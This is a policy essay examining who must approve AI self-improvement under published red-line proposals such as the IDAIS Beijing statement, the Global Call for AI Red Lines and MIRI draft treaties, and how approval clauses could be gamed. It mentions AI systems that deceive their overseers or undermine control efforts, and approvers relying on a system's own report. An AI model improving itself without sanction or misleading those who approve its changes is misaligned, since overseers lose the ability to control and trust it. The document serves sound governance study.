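# Who must approve AI self-improvement: the approving authority in published calls for a ban

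## What self-improvement is and what a rule on approval must settle

AI self-improvement means an AI system changing itself, or doing the research and engineering that produces a more capable one. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, writing that a capable enough machine could help design a better one, which could then help design another that was better still. AI systems now write code and run experiments at the companies that build them. Since 2024, scientists, campaigners and policy groups have published proposals to forbid self-improvement unless someone approves it.

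The texts differ on who must give approval, and some leave it open. Suppose a statute said only that no AI system may improve itself without approval. A developer (a company or laboratory that trains AI systems) could comply by having its own head of research sign a form in January covering everything its systems would do until December. If the approval had to come from a government agency, the same statute would create a licensing system, and if it had to come from a council of states, the statute would resemble arms control. Whether the ban restrains anyone therefore depends in large part on the approving authority, meaning the person or body whose consent makes an otherwise forbidden act permissible.

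### The texts and their legal standing

None of these texts binds anyone. The earliest is an expert statement, the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The computer scientists Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell started this series of meetings in 2023, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The scientists write that they "propose" red lines, which are specific AI behaviors or uses that a text rules out. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, labels the statement "enacted", which means only that the organization adopted its own text. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the participants also presented the proposal to senior Chinese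 officials, who expressed enthusiasm, though that does not commit any government to anything.

The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent signatories endorsed its short appeal for governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. The ban on unauthorized self-improvement appears as an example in the campaign's frequently asked questions, not in the appeal itself, and a note there says the answers may not capture every signatory's views. The campaign also does not focus on endorsing any specific red line. A signature on the Call is therefore rather weak evidence that the signatory supports this ban.

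*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by the private campaign group ControlAI, comes closer to legislation. It addresses policymakers directly and proposes laws and institutions that countries should set up at once to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, has published draft treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft agreement between states. A related text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, opens with its writers' admission that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and they offer it as an illustrative example. A treaty binds states that have consented to it, but these are researchers'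 proposals, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement concedes that states are unlikely to move straight to it. Proposals for national law likewise have no legal force until a legislature passes them.

Asking whether a developer "complies" with any of these texts therefore means asking what it could still do if a legislature or a group of states adopted the wording as it stands. A short consensus statement by scientists need not include a schedule of penalties, as a statute might. But later texts borrow from earlier ones, and the Global Call cites the Beijing statement as a precedent. An ambiguity that does little harm in a declaration can do much more once someone copies it into law.

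### Three acts that go by one name

*Self-improvement* covers several activities, and researchers use the word inconsistently. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that terms such as "self-refine", "self-play" and "self-evolve" lump together very different ambitions. A rule on approval must distinguish three acts.

A system can alter its own code or its own weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write software. In each round, the procedure selects parent agents from an archive, has them modify their own code, and adds promising offspring to the archive while discarding the rest. The design assumes that an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at improving itself, because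 changing its own code is a coding task. The agent is not allowed to change the procedure for choosing parents.

Changes to a model's weights are familiar, which makes a ban on self-improvement hard to draft. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, sort the meanings that researchers give to self-improvement. These include models that invent their own practice tasks, models that score their own answers and learn from the scores, and gradient descent, the standard procedure by which a neural network adjusts its weights to fit data. A ban that counted gradient descent as a way for a model to "improve itself" would forbid most of machine learning.

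A system can also build a successor. An AI could choose the design of a new model, prepare the data, write the training code, launch the run and test the result. The old system would be unchanged, so a rule about systems changing "themselves" would not cover this case. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says more generally that recursive improvement, in which the gains of one cycle feed the next, can run through an arrangement of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and hardware, with no single AI rewriting itself. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet".

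Lastly, a system can do part of the research that humans direct. For example, an engineer asks a coding agent whether a cleaner dataset would help the next model. The agent writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results, and the engineer decides what to do with them. This is everyday work at AI companies. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) would count it as recursive improvement, which it defines broadly as AI facilitating its own research and development so that better systems can facilitate it further. Under Anthropic's definition, no system yet does what the ban would forbid. The same sentence in a law could therefore cover much of a laboratory's daily work or none of it, depending on which definition its drafters had in mind.

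There is no natural boundary between helping with research and building a successor. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025, and 17 of them described much the same gradual progression. At first AI speeds up researchers who remain in charge of every step. Later it handles whole sub-tasks while humans set the direction. In the end it runs complete research cycles alone. *Automated AI research* is AI research and engineering that AI systems mostly carry out, with or without human supervision, and a laboratory could reach it gradually without ever deciding to. One professor in the study expected companies to speed up the process because at the last stage the human becomes the bottleneck.

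A human who takes part in the work may also have more or less control over it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a definition under which an AI "leads" work when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". The definition does not require the human to understand the output. Weston and Foerster want a more demanding arrangement they call co-improvement, in which people and AI systems do the research together and people's understanding grows along with the AI's. Either arrangement would satisfy a rule that requires only a human's approval.

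### Three possible approvers

The developer is the nearest candidate. Its engineers know the system, they are present when the question comes up, and asking them takes little time. But they work for a company that stands to gain from approval. In 12 of the 25 interviews that Field and colleagues conducted, competitive advantage came up as a reason for companies to keep research-capable models to themselves. Any manager who decides whether such a model may continue its work faces the same pressure. "The developer" is also vague, since it could mean the engineer at the keyboard, a safety committee or the chief executive. A text that calls for human approval without specifying whose, as the Beijing statement does, leaves that choice to the company.

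A national regulator is a public body with legal power to grant or refuse permission within one country. It does not profit from the model, and it can impose penalties. But its authority is limited to that country, and it may not know what companies there are doing. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. Existing rules often take effect when a product reaches the public. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* argues that such rules do not address risks from automated AI research, which can take place entirely inside a company.

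An international body would draw its authority from an agreement among states and would apply the same rules in all of them. The organizers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* give the usual argument for a treaty, which is that companies could otherwise move to whichever country is least strict. They suggest a technical verification body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. But a text may create an international body to verify compliance and still leave permission to national governments. Where the international body does grant permission, its voting rule determines whose consent is needed. One MIRI draft has a council of fifteen states decide by majority when it cannot reach consensus. The other begins with a council of two, the United States and China, and requires them to agree.

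### Five questions for every text

Naming the approver is only part of a workable rule. An approval clause, the words that forbid self-improvement unless someone has consented, has to answer five questions:

1. Who approves?
2. Which acts need approval?
3. When must approval come, and how long does it last?
4. On what evidence does the approver decide?
5. Who checks, and what follows if approval is missing?

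Building permit rules settle all of these questions. Say a homeowner wants to remove a load-bearing wall. The town's building department decides whether to allow it. The rules require a permit for structural work but not for painting. The owner must have the permit before work starts, and it lapses if no work is done within a set period. The department reviews drawings and an engineer's calculations. An inspector visits the site, and if the owner removed the wall without a permit, the department can stop the work, fine the owner or order repairs. Details differ from town to town, but a builder who has read the local rules knows what to do.

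Self-improvement is harder to fit into such a scheme than a wall is, partly because it is harder to define which acts need approval. Permission has to come before a change is made, but only testing shows whether the change is an *improvement*. *ReSI* (2026) cites a useful distinction by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy between self-modification, self-improvement within a fixed algorithm, and recursive self-improvement, in which each version is better at optimizing the next. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, discards many of the modified agents it produces. A rule that applies only after an improvement is proven comes too late, while a rule that covers every attempted change includes a lot of harmless tinkering. Several of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed saw the same problem with red lines in general. A phrase like "autonomous self-improvement" is hard to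 measure, but the more concrete the test that replaces it, the further the test moves from the danger people had in mind.

Many proposals instead use a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a rule applies. Computation is counted in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total in a training run measures the run's size. The agreement that MIRI summarizes, for example, would require monitoring above 10^22 FLOP and prohibit any training above 10^24. By 2025, about 30 models had exceeded ten times that limit. Inspectors can, at least in principle, check how much computation a run used, but that doesn't show whether people or an AI designed the run. An agent that rewrites the program around a model without changing the model's weights does no training, so it adds nothing to the count.

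Timing raises a different problem because software can change quickly. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, a software agent that revises its own tools while working on a task. No official could approve each revision. The practical answer is a standing approval, given in advance for a whole class of later acts. Unless the rule limits standing approvals, an official could sign once in January for the whole year. But a rule that requires fresh consent for every act bans such systems in practice, even if it nominally allows them with approval.

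The evidence given to an approver matters because an approver who cannot follow the work can only trust whoever presents it. *Comprehension Audits* reports an argument that oversight becomes meaningless once human understanding falls below a critical level. It also quotes a description of AI development in which hundreds to thousands of agents run at once and people step in only in exceptional cases. Under those conditions, an approver may read only a summary written by another AI. A rule can require more, such as test results, access to code and data, or a demonstration that some human understands the change, but each addition slows the research.

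The interviewees were pessimistic about checking compliance. One company researcher called it "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were keeping to such rules, and some thought enforcement would need authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. The interviewees split over red lines, but almost all favored transparency measures, such as a duty to report how far a company has automated its research. A reporting duty is easier to ask for than an approval requirement but weaker, because a company can proceed once it has told the authorities, without waiting for an answer.

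The consequences of a breach have to take account of what can be undone. A developer can delete a model that it made without permission, but its staff will still know how they made it, and it cannot recall any copy that has left the company. A power to stop the work while it is under way therefore does more than a fine afterwards.

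## The 2024 Beijing statement: approval by an unspecified human

The second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety took place at the Aman Summer Palace in Beijing on March 10 and 11, 2024. The Safe AI Forum, then a project of the nonprofit FAR.AI, hosted it with the Beijing Academy of AI. On the first day, the participants discussed the technical and political sides of AI risk and agreed on a text. On the second day, they met Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.ai, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

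The organizers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists twenty-five signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and the four founders of the series. Others were specialists in governance, such as Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. A few led AI work at Chinese companies, including Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance. Nobody from the large American AI companies signed. If "human approval" means approval inside the company, people in Zhang's or Li's position could give it.

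The scientists offered their red lines as "an international coordination mechanism" and compared the task with the cooperation that helped avert nuclear war. Besides self-improvement, the list covers AI systems that seek power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out damaging cyberattacks on their own, or deceive the people responsible for them. The scientists planned to add to it at later meetings. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who signed, found "remarkable agreement" on the red lines, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024), but the text does not specify who may let an AI system cross one.

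### The clause, phrase by phrase

In AGORA's copy, the statement by IDAIS scientists says that "No AI system should be able to" make copies of itself, or to improve itself, unless it has "explicit human approval and assistance".

Read literally, *be able to* in the self-improvement red line restricts an AI system's abilities. A system would breach it as soon as it could improve itself unaided, even if it never did. The red line on power restricts conduct instead. It says that no AI system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence", so a system that could seize power but never tried would comply.

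It is unclear, though, whether ability means skill alone or also requires the means to use it. Suppose a model can do everything a good machine-learning engineer can do, but its developer has given it no access to its own weights and no computers to train on. If skill alone counts, the clause forbids anyone to build an AI that is a good enough engineer, and the exception for approval has no obvious purpose. If means count too, the developer can comply by withholding access until somebody consents. The second interpretation fits the exception better, because approval then determines when the model gets access. It makes the clause a rule about design, under which developers must build every capable system so that it cannot improve itself without people's permission.

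The organizers, however, summarized the red line as a ban on developing AI systems that can "autonomously" replicate or improve, and the clause appears under the heading "Autonomous Replication or Improvement". Autonomy and lack of approval are different tests. If an engineer steers a system's changes but nobody has formally consented to them, the changes are unapproved but not autonomous. A legislature that copied the clause would have to decide which test it meant to apply.

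A second sentence extends the ban from an AI improving itself to an AI "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", which covers most cases where an AI builds a better successor. If an AI writes the training code for a run that engineers then launch, it has contributed to a new system, but whether it has created one is debatable. The statement also gives no measure for comparing abilities, so a narrow model that is better than its maker at chip design and worse at everything else could count either way. An AI may make plainly weaker systems without approval. For changes to the AI itself, the statement sets no minimum, so on paper a trivial improvement needs the same consent as a large one.

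Silence does not count as *explicit* approval. A manager who knows that a system is modifying itself and lets it run has not explicitly approved, and neither has a company whose software allows such changes by default. But a standing approval, such as one signature in January for the whole year, can be explicit. The word also does not require the approver to understand a change before consenting to it, or to keep a record.

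The word *human* excludes only another AI as the approver, which would matter to a company that wanted one model to supervise another. The approver need not hold an office, work for the developer, have any seniority or be independent of the project. If the word is taken literally, anyone who downloads a model with published weights could approve changes to it, and so could someone who stole a model.

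The words *and assistance* add a second condition, that a human must also help. Taken seriously, this is stricter than an ordinary licensing rule, because it forbids a fully automated cycle of improvement even if every government in the world agrees to it. But the statement sets no minimum for the help. An engineer who rewrites half the training code assists, but so, arguably, does one who presses the button that starts the run, or a technician who keeps the data center cool. If help that small counts, the condition excludes nothing, because people look after the machines that every AI system runs on.

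Later restatements tend to omit this condition. The World Economic Forum (2025), which points to the Beijing statement for a similar concept, gives "unauthorized self-replication" as an example of a red line, omitting both improvement and assistance. The Global Call also restates the clause as a ban on what is unauthorized.

### An employee or a public official

On one reading, any employee whom the developer authorizes can approve. This improves on the literal text, which doesn't mention authorization, but stays close to what the scientists wrote. They named public bodies where they had them in mind. The rest of the statement mentions governments, domestic regulators and multilateral institutions, and the line on deception refers to a system's "designers or regulators", while the approval clause says only *human*.

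The phrase *and assistance* supports the same reading. The adjective *human* modifies both *approval* and *assistance*, so the human who approves most naturally belongs to the same group as the human who assists. The people who help an AI system to improve are engineers. A regulator may inspect that work but would not normally take part in it.

On the other reading, the approver should be a public body. This reading draws on the second half of the statement, a "Roadmap to Red Line Enforcement" that deals largely with governments. Bengio similarly described the red lines as ones that "governments around the world should impose" on AI development and deployment, in a Financial Times report that Today in the Markets reposted. But a government can impose a ban and leave someone else to grant the exceptions. For example, the state requires a surgeon to get consent, but the patient decides whether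 to give it.

The case for a public approver therefore has to rest on the particular duties in the roadmap.

| Duty in the Beijing statement | What a government could see | What a government could stop | Consent before the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of models and training runs above a threshold | The most advanced AI within its borders | Distribution and operation of dangerous models | No requirement |
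| Domestic requirements, aligned worldwide | Depends on the requirements | Depends on the requirements | Possible, but no requirement |
| International audit of each country's regulations | Whether a country's rules meet the global standard | That country's access to global markets | No requirement |
| Burden of proof on developers | The proof, if a government is its audience | No power mentioned | No requirement |

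Registration does the most to let a government see the work. The scientists wanted immediate registration of models and training runs above certain levels of computation or capability, to give governments "visibility" and "levers". Those levers apply to a model's distribution and operation, which come after someone has made it. A power over operation could perhaps cover a model that a company uses only in-house. But registration does not require a developer to get approval first, so the developer could carry on unless the government intervened.

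The international audit examines a country's regulations, and a country that fails loses access to global markets. Auditors would not review a developer's plan for a self-improving system, so a country whose laws met the standard could pass even while a laboratory there was starting such a system.

The burden of proof comes closest to requiring prior permission. The scientists put the onus on developers to "convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed", and suggested rigorous evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Developers would have to demonstrate this before going ahead. But the scientists did not specify who must be convinced or give anyone the power to reject the demonstration. A developer that published its evaluations and then went ahead could argue that it had met this duty.

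That leaves the domestic requirements, where a licensing rule would fit. A regulator in one country could forbid self-improvement without its own written permission, while a regulator in another could require a signed form from the company's head of research. Both could cite the same sentence of the Beijing statement. The roadmap would require the two countries to align their rules, but it does not determine which rule they should adopt.

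Even a government that used all of these powers would not become the approver. The powers exist to stop AI systems from crossing the red lines, and a system crosses this one only if it can improve itself without a human's approval and assistance. A developer could keep approval within the company and still satisfy the regulator by proving that its systems cannot improve themselves unless a member of its own staff consents and takes part.

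The text therefore favors the first reading, though the scientists may well have hoped for the second. Two months after Beijing, several of them, including Hinton, Yao and Dawn Song, were among the 25 people who wrote a paper in *Science* on what governments should do about advanced AI. According to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), they asked for fast-acting public institutions with expert staff, and for safety cases, structured arguments by which a developer shows that its system cannot cause harm. They also compared the US AI Safety Institute's budget of $10 million a year with the $6.7 billion budget of the Food and Drug Administration, which decides on new medicines. An office with $10 million could have kept a register of models, but it is hard to see how it could have judged a steady stream of requests to let AI systems change themselves.

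Among the signatories, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has come closest to offering a later explanation. In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, Zeng, Guan and colleagues call the origin of the Beijing red lines "somewhat ad hoc" but accept that the statement was a first step. They repeat the words "human approval and assistance" without defining them. Their own list of red lines places self-improvement under a ban on AI systems independently researching technologies that pose substantial risks or bring people no clear benefit. Where such research goes ahead, they want "stringent oversight by human authorities" at each stage.

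The word "authorities" suggests people who hold an office. Zeng and his co-authors may have meant to require someone more senior for research than for power grids and other infrastructure, where a separate rule lets "human operators" authorize changes. But they do not specify whether the authorities belong to a government or a company, and they require oversight, which is not the same as consent. Since they require it at every stage, a single yearly signature would probably not be enough.

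A statement can assign responsibility in a few words. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026), which is not an IDAIS text, states that "no organisation should initiate, and no government should permit" fully automated recursive self-improvement without the means to monitor and halt it. This gives both companies and governments a duty. But the condition is a technical safeguard, so a government could meet its duty and still permit every laboratory that has those means.

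### Venice, Shanghai and London

The scientists filled part of the gap at their next meeting, in Venice in September 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) requires developers to prove to "domestic authorities" that no system they build or release will cross red lines like those drawn up in Beijing. The official Chinese translation, in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), is slightly more specific, translating "domestic authorities" as 本国监管部门, the regulatory departments of the developer's own country.

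A developer that has to prove a point to a regulator is close to needing the regulator's permission, but the signatories did not say what happens if the regulator remains unconvinced. They also did not change what the developer has to prove, which is that no system will cross the Beijing lines. The Beijing line on self-improvement still depends on the approval of an unspecified human.

Venice contains one provision for consent in advance. It applies to models above an early-warning threshold, meaning a level of ability at which a model may cross a red line or come close to it. For these, "states could require that independent experts approve a developer's safety case" before further training or deployment. Including further training matters a good deal for self-improvement because it extends the provision to models that a company never releases. The approvers would be outside experts rather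 than the developer or, strictly, the government, though the government would make their consent compulsory.

This is an approval rule, though a tentative one. The scientists wrote that states *should* mandate regular testing and independent audits, but in the next sentence wrote only that states *could* require expert approval. They did not specify who would appoint the experts or whether a government could overrule them. The experts would approve a safety case, an argument that a system is safe, which might cover months of later changes. If the safety case described a process for a model to modify itself, one approval could cover every later modification unless the state set an expiry date. An agent that rewrites the software around a model without changing its weights might never reach the point of "further training".

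The summary near the beginning of the statement asks for a safety case only before developers *deploy* a model above the threshold. Further training is mentioned only later, in the detailed section. A law based on the summary would let a developer run self-improving systems internally indefinitely without presenting a safety case to anyone.

The Venice signatories gave international institutions a coordinating role. Under the plan Tobin described in the New York Times, each country would register the AI systems within its borders, and national authorities would agree on red lines and warning signs under an international body. Over time, that body could set verification standards and commit to using them to enforce national rules. It would not receive requests from developers. The signatories included Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Ong Chen Hui of Singapore's Infocomm and Media Development Authority,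 who work for a company that might one day make such a request and a regulator that might receive it.

The fourth dialogue met in Shanghai in July 2025 and focused on deception by AI systems. The organizers' summary on *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists three requests. Developers should have to provide safety assurance through evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and monitoring before and after release. States should agree on "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Researchers should work on systems that are safe by design. None of these requests specifies who may permit self-improvement. Verification shows whether a developer has followed a rule, but someone else must still decide when to grant an exception.

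The Shanghai signatories also held that some AI systems already have the capability and propensity to "undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". A human approving a change under the Beijing clause, relying on the system's own report, could then be approving something quite different. The Beijing scientists had seen this danger, since their fifth red line forbids systems that can consistently mislead designers or regulators about the other four. But their approval clause does not require the approver to have evidence from a source other than the system.

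At their London meeting in April 2026, the scientists turned to cyberattacks and biological weapons. The full text, in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), has no clause on self-improvement, and loss of control over AI appears there only as a future risk. On biology, though, the signatories were clearer about who should judge than they had been in Beijing. They wanted public authorities to have early access to potentially dangerous systems so that "consequential judgements are not left to developers alone". That is also the natural argument for a public approver of self-improvement, but the signatories did not apply it there.

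Hinton and Bengio made a similar argument about hacking in October 2026, when they and around 400 other scientists asked for an international body to oversee AI systems with advanced cyber capabilities. They argued that voluntary industry commitments were not enough, as CNA reported in *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The body would set standards for containing such systems and keep a register of security incidents. Neither task would give it the power to decide whether an AI system may improve itself.

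## The Global Call for AI Red Lines: authorization without a named authorizer

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, signed by more than 300 prominent people, is four short paragraphs long. The first half describes dangers, including engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and the loss of "meaningful human control". The second half urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The call does not specify what governments should forbid or who could grant exceptions, and it does not mention self-improvement.

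The ban on unauthorized self-improvement appears only in the campaign's frequently asked questions (FAQ). The 2026 edition, under the appeal's French title, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, gives ten examples of possible red lines. Six concern what people do with AI, such as mass surveillance. The other four concern what AI systems do, and one of these covers both self-improvement and self-replication. The organizers endorse no specific red line and leave exact definitions to "scientific-diplomatic dialogues".

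The self-improvement example in the Global Call for AI Red Lines would prohibit developing and deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". This wording has not changed since the campaign began in September 2025, although the organizers have added examples on children's safety and mass persuasion. They have also expanded a one-sentence example on cyberattacks into a list of specific abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

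### What changed after Beijing

The organizers credit the entry to a "Consensus from high-level Chinese and US Scientists", which must mean the IDAIS Beijing statement, but the wording is their own. The Beijing statement required "explicit human approval and assistance", while the FAQ omits assistance. The assistance condition was weak, but it was the only part of the clause that a signature alone could not satisfy. Without it, a laboratory could let its AI agents choose an experiment, train on the results and install the improved version of themselves with no human doing any of the work, as long as somebody had authorized it.

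The FAQ also omits the Beijing sentence on successors and covers only systems that improve "themselves". A model that trained a larger one would not have improved itself, nor would it have replicated, because the larger model is not a copy. The omission may be an accident of condensing two sentences into one line. But a law that copied the line would not cover an AI that builds its own successor, which is what Anthropic means by recursive self-improvement.

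The FAQ is closer to usable law in one respect. Its ban on *developing and deploying* applies to companies and people, while the Beijing clause begins with "No AI system", and a court cannot fine an AI system. The word "developing" also covers models that a company keeps for its own use.

It is less clear what the authorization is for. The words "without explicit human authorization" come right after "improving themselves", so the most natural reading is that no one may build a system that can improve itself unless the system must first get a human's consent. That is a rule about design, like the Beijing clause. But the phrase could also go with "development and deployment", in which case developers would need authorization to build a self-improving system. One consent at the start of the project would then cover everything the system did afterwards.

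*Authorization* is slightly more formal than *approval* and suggests a person who is entitled to consent, which would rule out someone who had stolen the model. Inside a company, though, the company decides who is entitled. The organizers don't seem to have attached much weight to the choice of word. Elsewhere in the FAQ, they summarize the Beijing statement as restricting systems that replicate or evolve "without human oversight", although a person can oversee a process without having consented to it.

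### Who decides what is significant

The word "significantly" in the FAQ sets a minimum size for the improvements that need consent, which the Beijing clause does not. An agent that fixes a bug in its own tools would therefore need no consent. But somebody has to judge before each change whether the improvement is significant, and the organizers don't say who would judge or how to measure it. In practice the developer would judge first, because it runs the tests.

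Small steps make it harder to tell when authorization is needed. Suppose a laboratory treats any gain below 5 percent on its internal tests as insignificant, and its agent improves itself by 3 percent at a time. After twenty rounds the agent scores about 80 percent higher, and no single round needed authorization. The ban's wording doesn't settle whether the rounds should be added up. A regulator could argue that they should, because the ban covers systems *capable of* significant improvement. The laboratory could answer that it assessed each improvement separately, as the rule seemed to require.

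The signed appeal asks that red lines build on companies' voluntary commitments, so those commitments are one source of definitions. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, director of the French Center for AI Safety and a lead organizer of the Call, offered OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement as an example that was already operational. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if AI produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for instance, in four weeks) and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

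OpenAI's threshold is far more precise than "significantly", but its speed test can be met only after months of very fast progress, and OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator. OpenAI would also decide both whether it had reached the threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough to continue. Anthropic's comparable threshold in 2025 was two years' worth of average progress within one year. The two companies measure from different baselines, but a laboratory that had roughly tripled its pace could be past Anthropic's threshold and well short of OpenAI's. Segerie himself has described the red lines in companies' commitments as mostly vague and not yet implementable.

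*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* (2025), an article on the OECD's AI website that accompanies the Call, treats an AI "copying or improving itself without human approval" as easier to define than an AI seeking power, because copying and improvement involve identifiable actions and outcomes. This is convincing for copying, since a copy either exists or doesn't, but identifying an improvement also requires a way to measure it.

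The article proposes a way to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable behavior. Policymakers, regulators and experts would mark some behavior as clearly acceptable and some as clearly unacceptable, then work through cases until little remained in between. Developers would have to prove that their systems stay on the acceptable side. Public officials and experts would therefore decide what "significant" means, which is more than the FAQ offers. The article still does not specify whose approval lifts the ban. It also concedes that developers of today's language models probably cannot supply the proof, so a regulator who insisted on it would in effect require them to redesign their systems.

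### Enforcement is a separate job

The organizers write that there is no single global authority for AI, so a treaty, national governments and an international verification body would probably share the work of enforcing the red lines. A hypothetical case can help show whether any of the three would also authorize self-improvement. A model is ready to retrain itself by a method that should make it much better at AI research, and the laboratory's head of research reads a summary and signs a form.

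The treaty would apply the same rule in every member country. But the rule requires a human's authorization, so the head of research could give it.

National governments would turn the treaty into domestic law and set up regulators to license advanced AI systems, carry out mandatory safety audits and punish violations severely. A license is the nearest thing in the FAQ to official permission. But a license to operate a system is not consent to a particular change in it, and the organizers do not require a licensed developer to seek approval before its model retrains itself. If the authorization is for building the system, a legislature could make the license the authorization and the regulator the authorizer. That law would be coherent, but the organizers did not propose it, and it would let a developer with a five-year license run self-improvement for the full term without further approval.

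The verification body would develop standard audits and check that systems from any company or country comply with the red lines. Its inspectors would ask the laboratory for proof of explicit human authorization, and the laboratory would show them the form recording it.

The organizers also want any future treaty to set up an independent body "to oversee implementation". States could let this body grant permission, as some draft treaties do, but the FAQ assigns it only oversight.

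### A red line that consent can lift

The FAQ defines red lines as prohibitions on things "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". The self-improvement entry does not fit this definition, because it allows self-improvement whenever a human authorizes it. It is the only one of the ten example prohibitions that a person can lift just by giving permission.

A few months earlier, Stuart Russell and eight other members of a World Economic Forum council had used a stricter idea of a red line. Their *AI red lines* (2025) distinguishes limits on what people may do with AI from limits on how AI systems may behave. The second kind applies whether or not a human has asked for the behavior. For example, an AI agent must not spy on people through webcams even if that would help with a legitimate request. If self-improvement were a red line in this sense, nobody could approve it.

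The Global Call for AI Red Lines includes a ban on systems that "autonomously create copies of themselves" in its list of nine behavioral red lines, but has no entry for self-improvement. It does not explain the omission, but its criteria suggest a reason. Under these criteria, a good red line is clear, applies everywhere in the same way, and forbids something obviously unacceptable. A ban on self-copying comes reasonably close to meeting all three. Self-improvement is not obviously unacceptable, since companies use AI to make better AI every day and their customers are glad of the results. People object to self-improvement that nobody responsible has agreed to, and a rule against that has to say who is responsible. A rule that required a regulator's consent in one country and a manager's in another would also fail to be universal.

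Russell and his co-authors still imply an authorizer, since they also call the forbidden copying "unauthorized". They are more careful in their ban on physical attacks, which allows a possible exception for explicitly authorized uses. Their example, regulated military applications under the laws of war, at least points to a body of law. They also stress that listing a red line does not mean they advocate making it law.

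The compliance measures discussed are registration, licensing and certification, all of which take place before a system's deployment. A laboratory that never deployed its self-improving model could skip all of them. The FAQ would be better suited to this case because it also covers development.

### The argument over leaving the approver open

Segerie defended the breadth of the Call in online discussions after its launch. Together with the FAQ, his comments amount to an argument with four premises:

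1. Red lines work only if rival states accept them, and rivals will accept only a minimum.
2. Each specific demand in the appeal costs signatures.
3. The organizers were unsure of the right wording, and a badly worded red line could do harm.
4. Diplomats and technical experts can supply the details later.

On the second premise, Segerie wrote that naming a specific red line "would have been likely suicidal for the whole project". The organizers also left out the word "extinction" because they expected that most heads of state and organizations would otherwise refuse to sign. On the third, he wrote that even the core team could not agree on wordings, and he thought some of the candidates would do more harm than good.

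The call's breadth helped to build a coalition. The companion article counted more than 200 individual signatories at the launch, and the campaign now counts over 300. They include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Wojciech Zaremba, one of its founders; Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer; and Ian Goodfellow, a principal scientist at Google DeepMind. No one from the large American companies had signed the Beijing statement. These four signed as individuals, and none of their companies is on the list of supporting organizations, though the Chinese developer Z.ai is. Someone in Pachocki's position could give "explicit human authorization" inside a laboratory, but his signature doesn't show whether he thinks he should, because the appeal doesn't address who should give it.

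Uncertainty about the wording is a better explanation than the prospect of losing signatures for why the FAQ names no authorizer. Losing signatures was a concern only for the *appeal*, and explains why its language is broad. Nobody signed the FAQ, so the organizers could have written "authorization by a public authority" in one of its examples at little risk.

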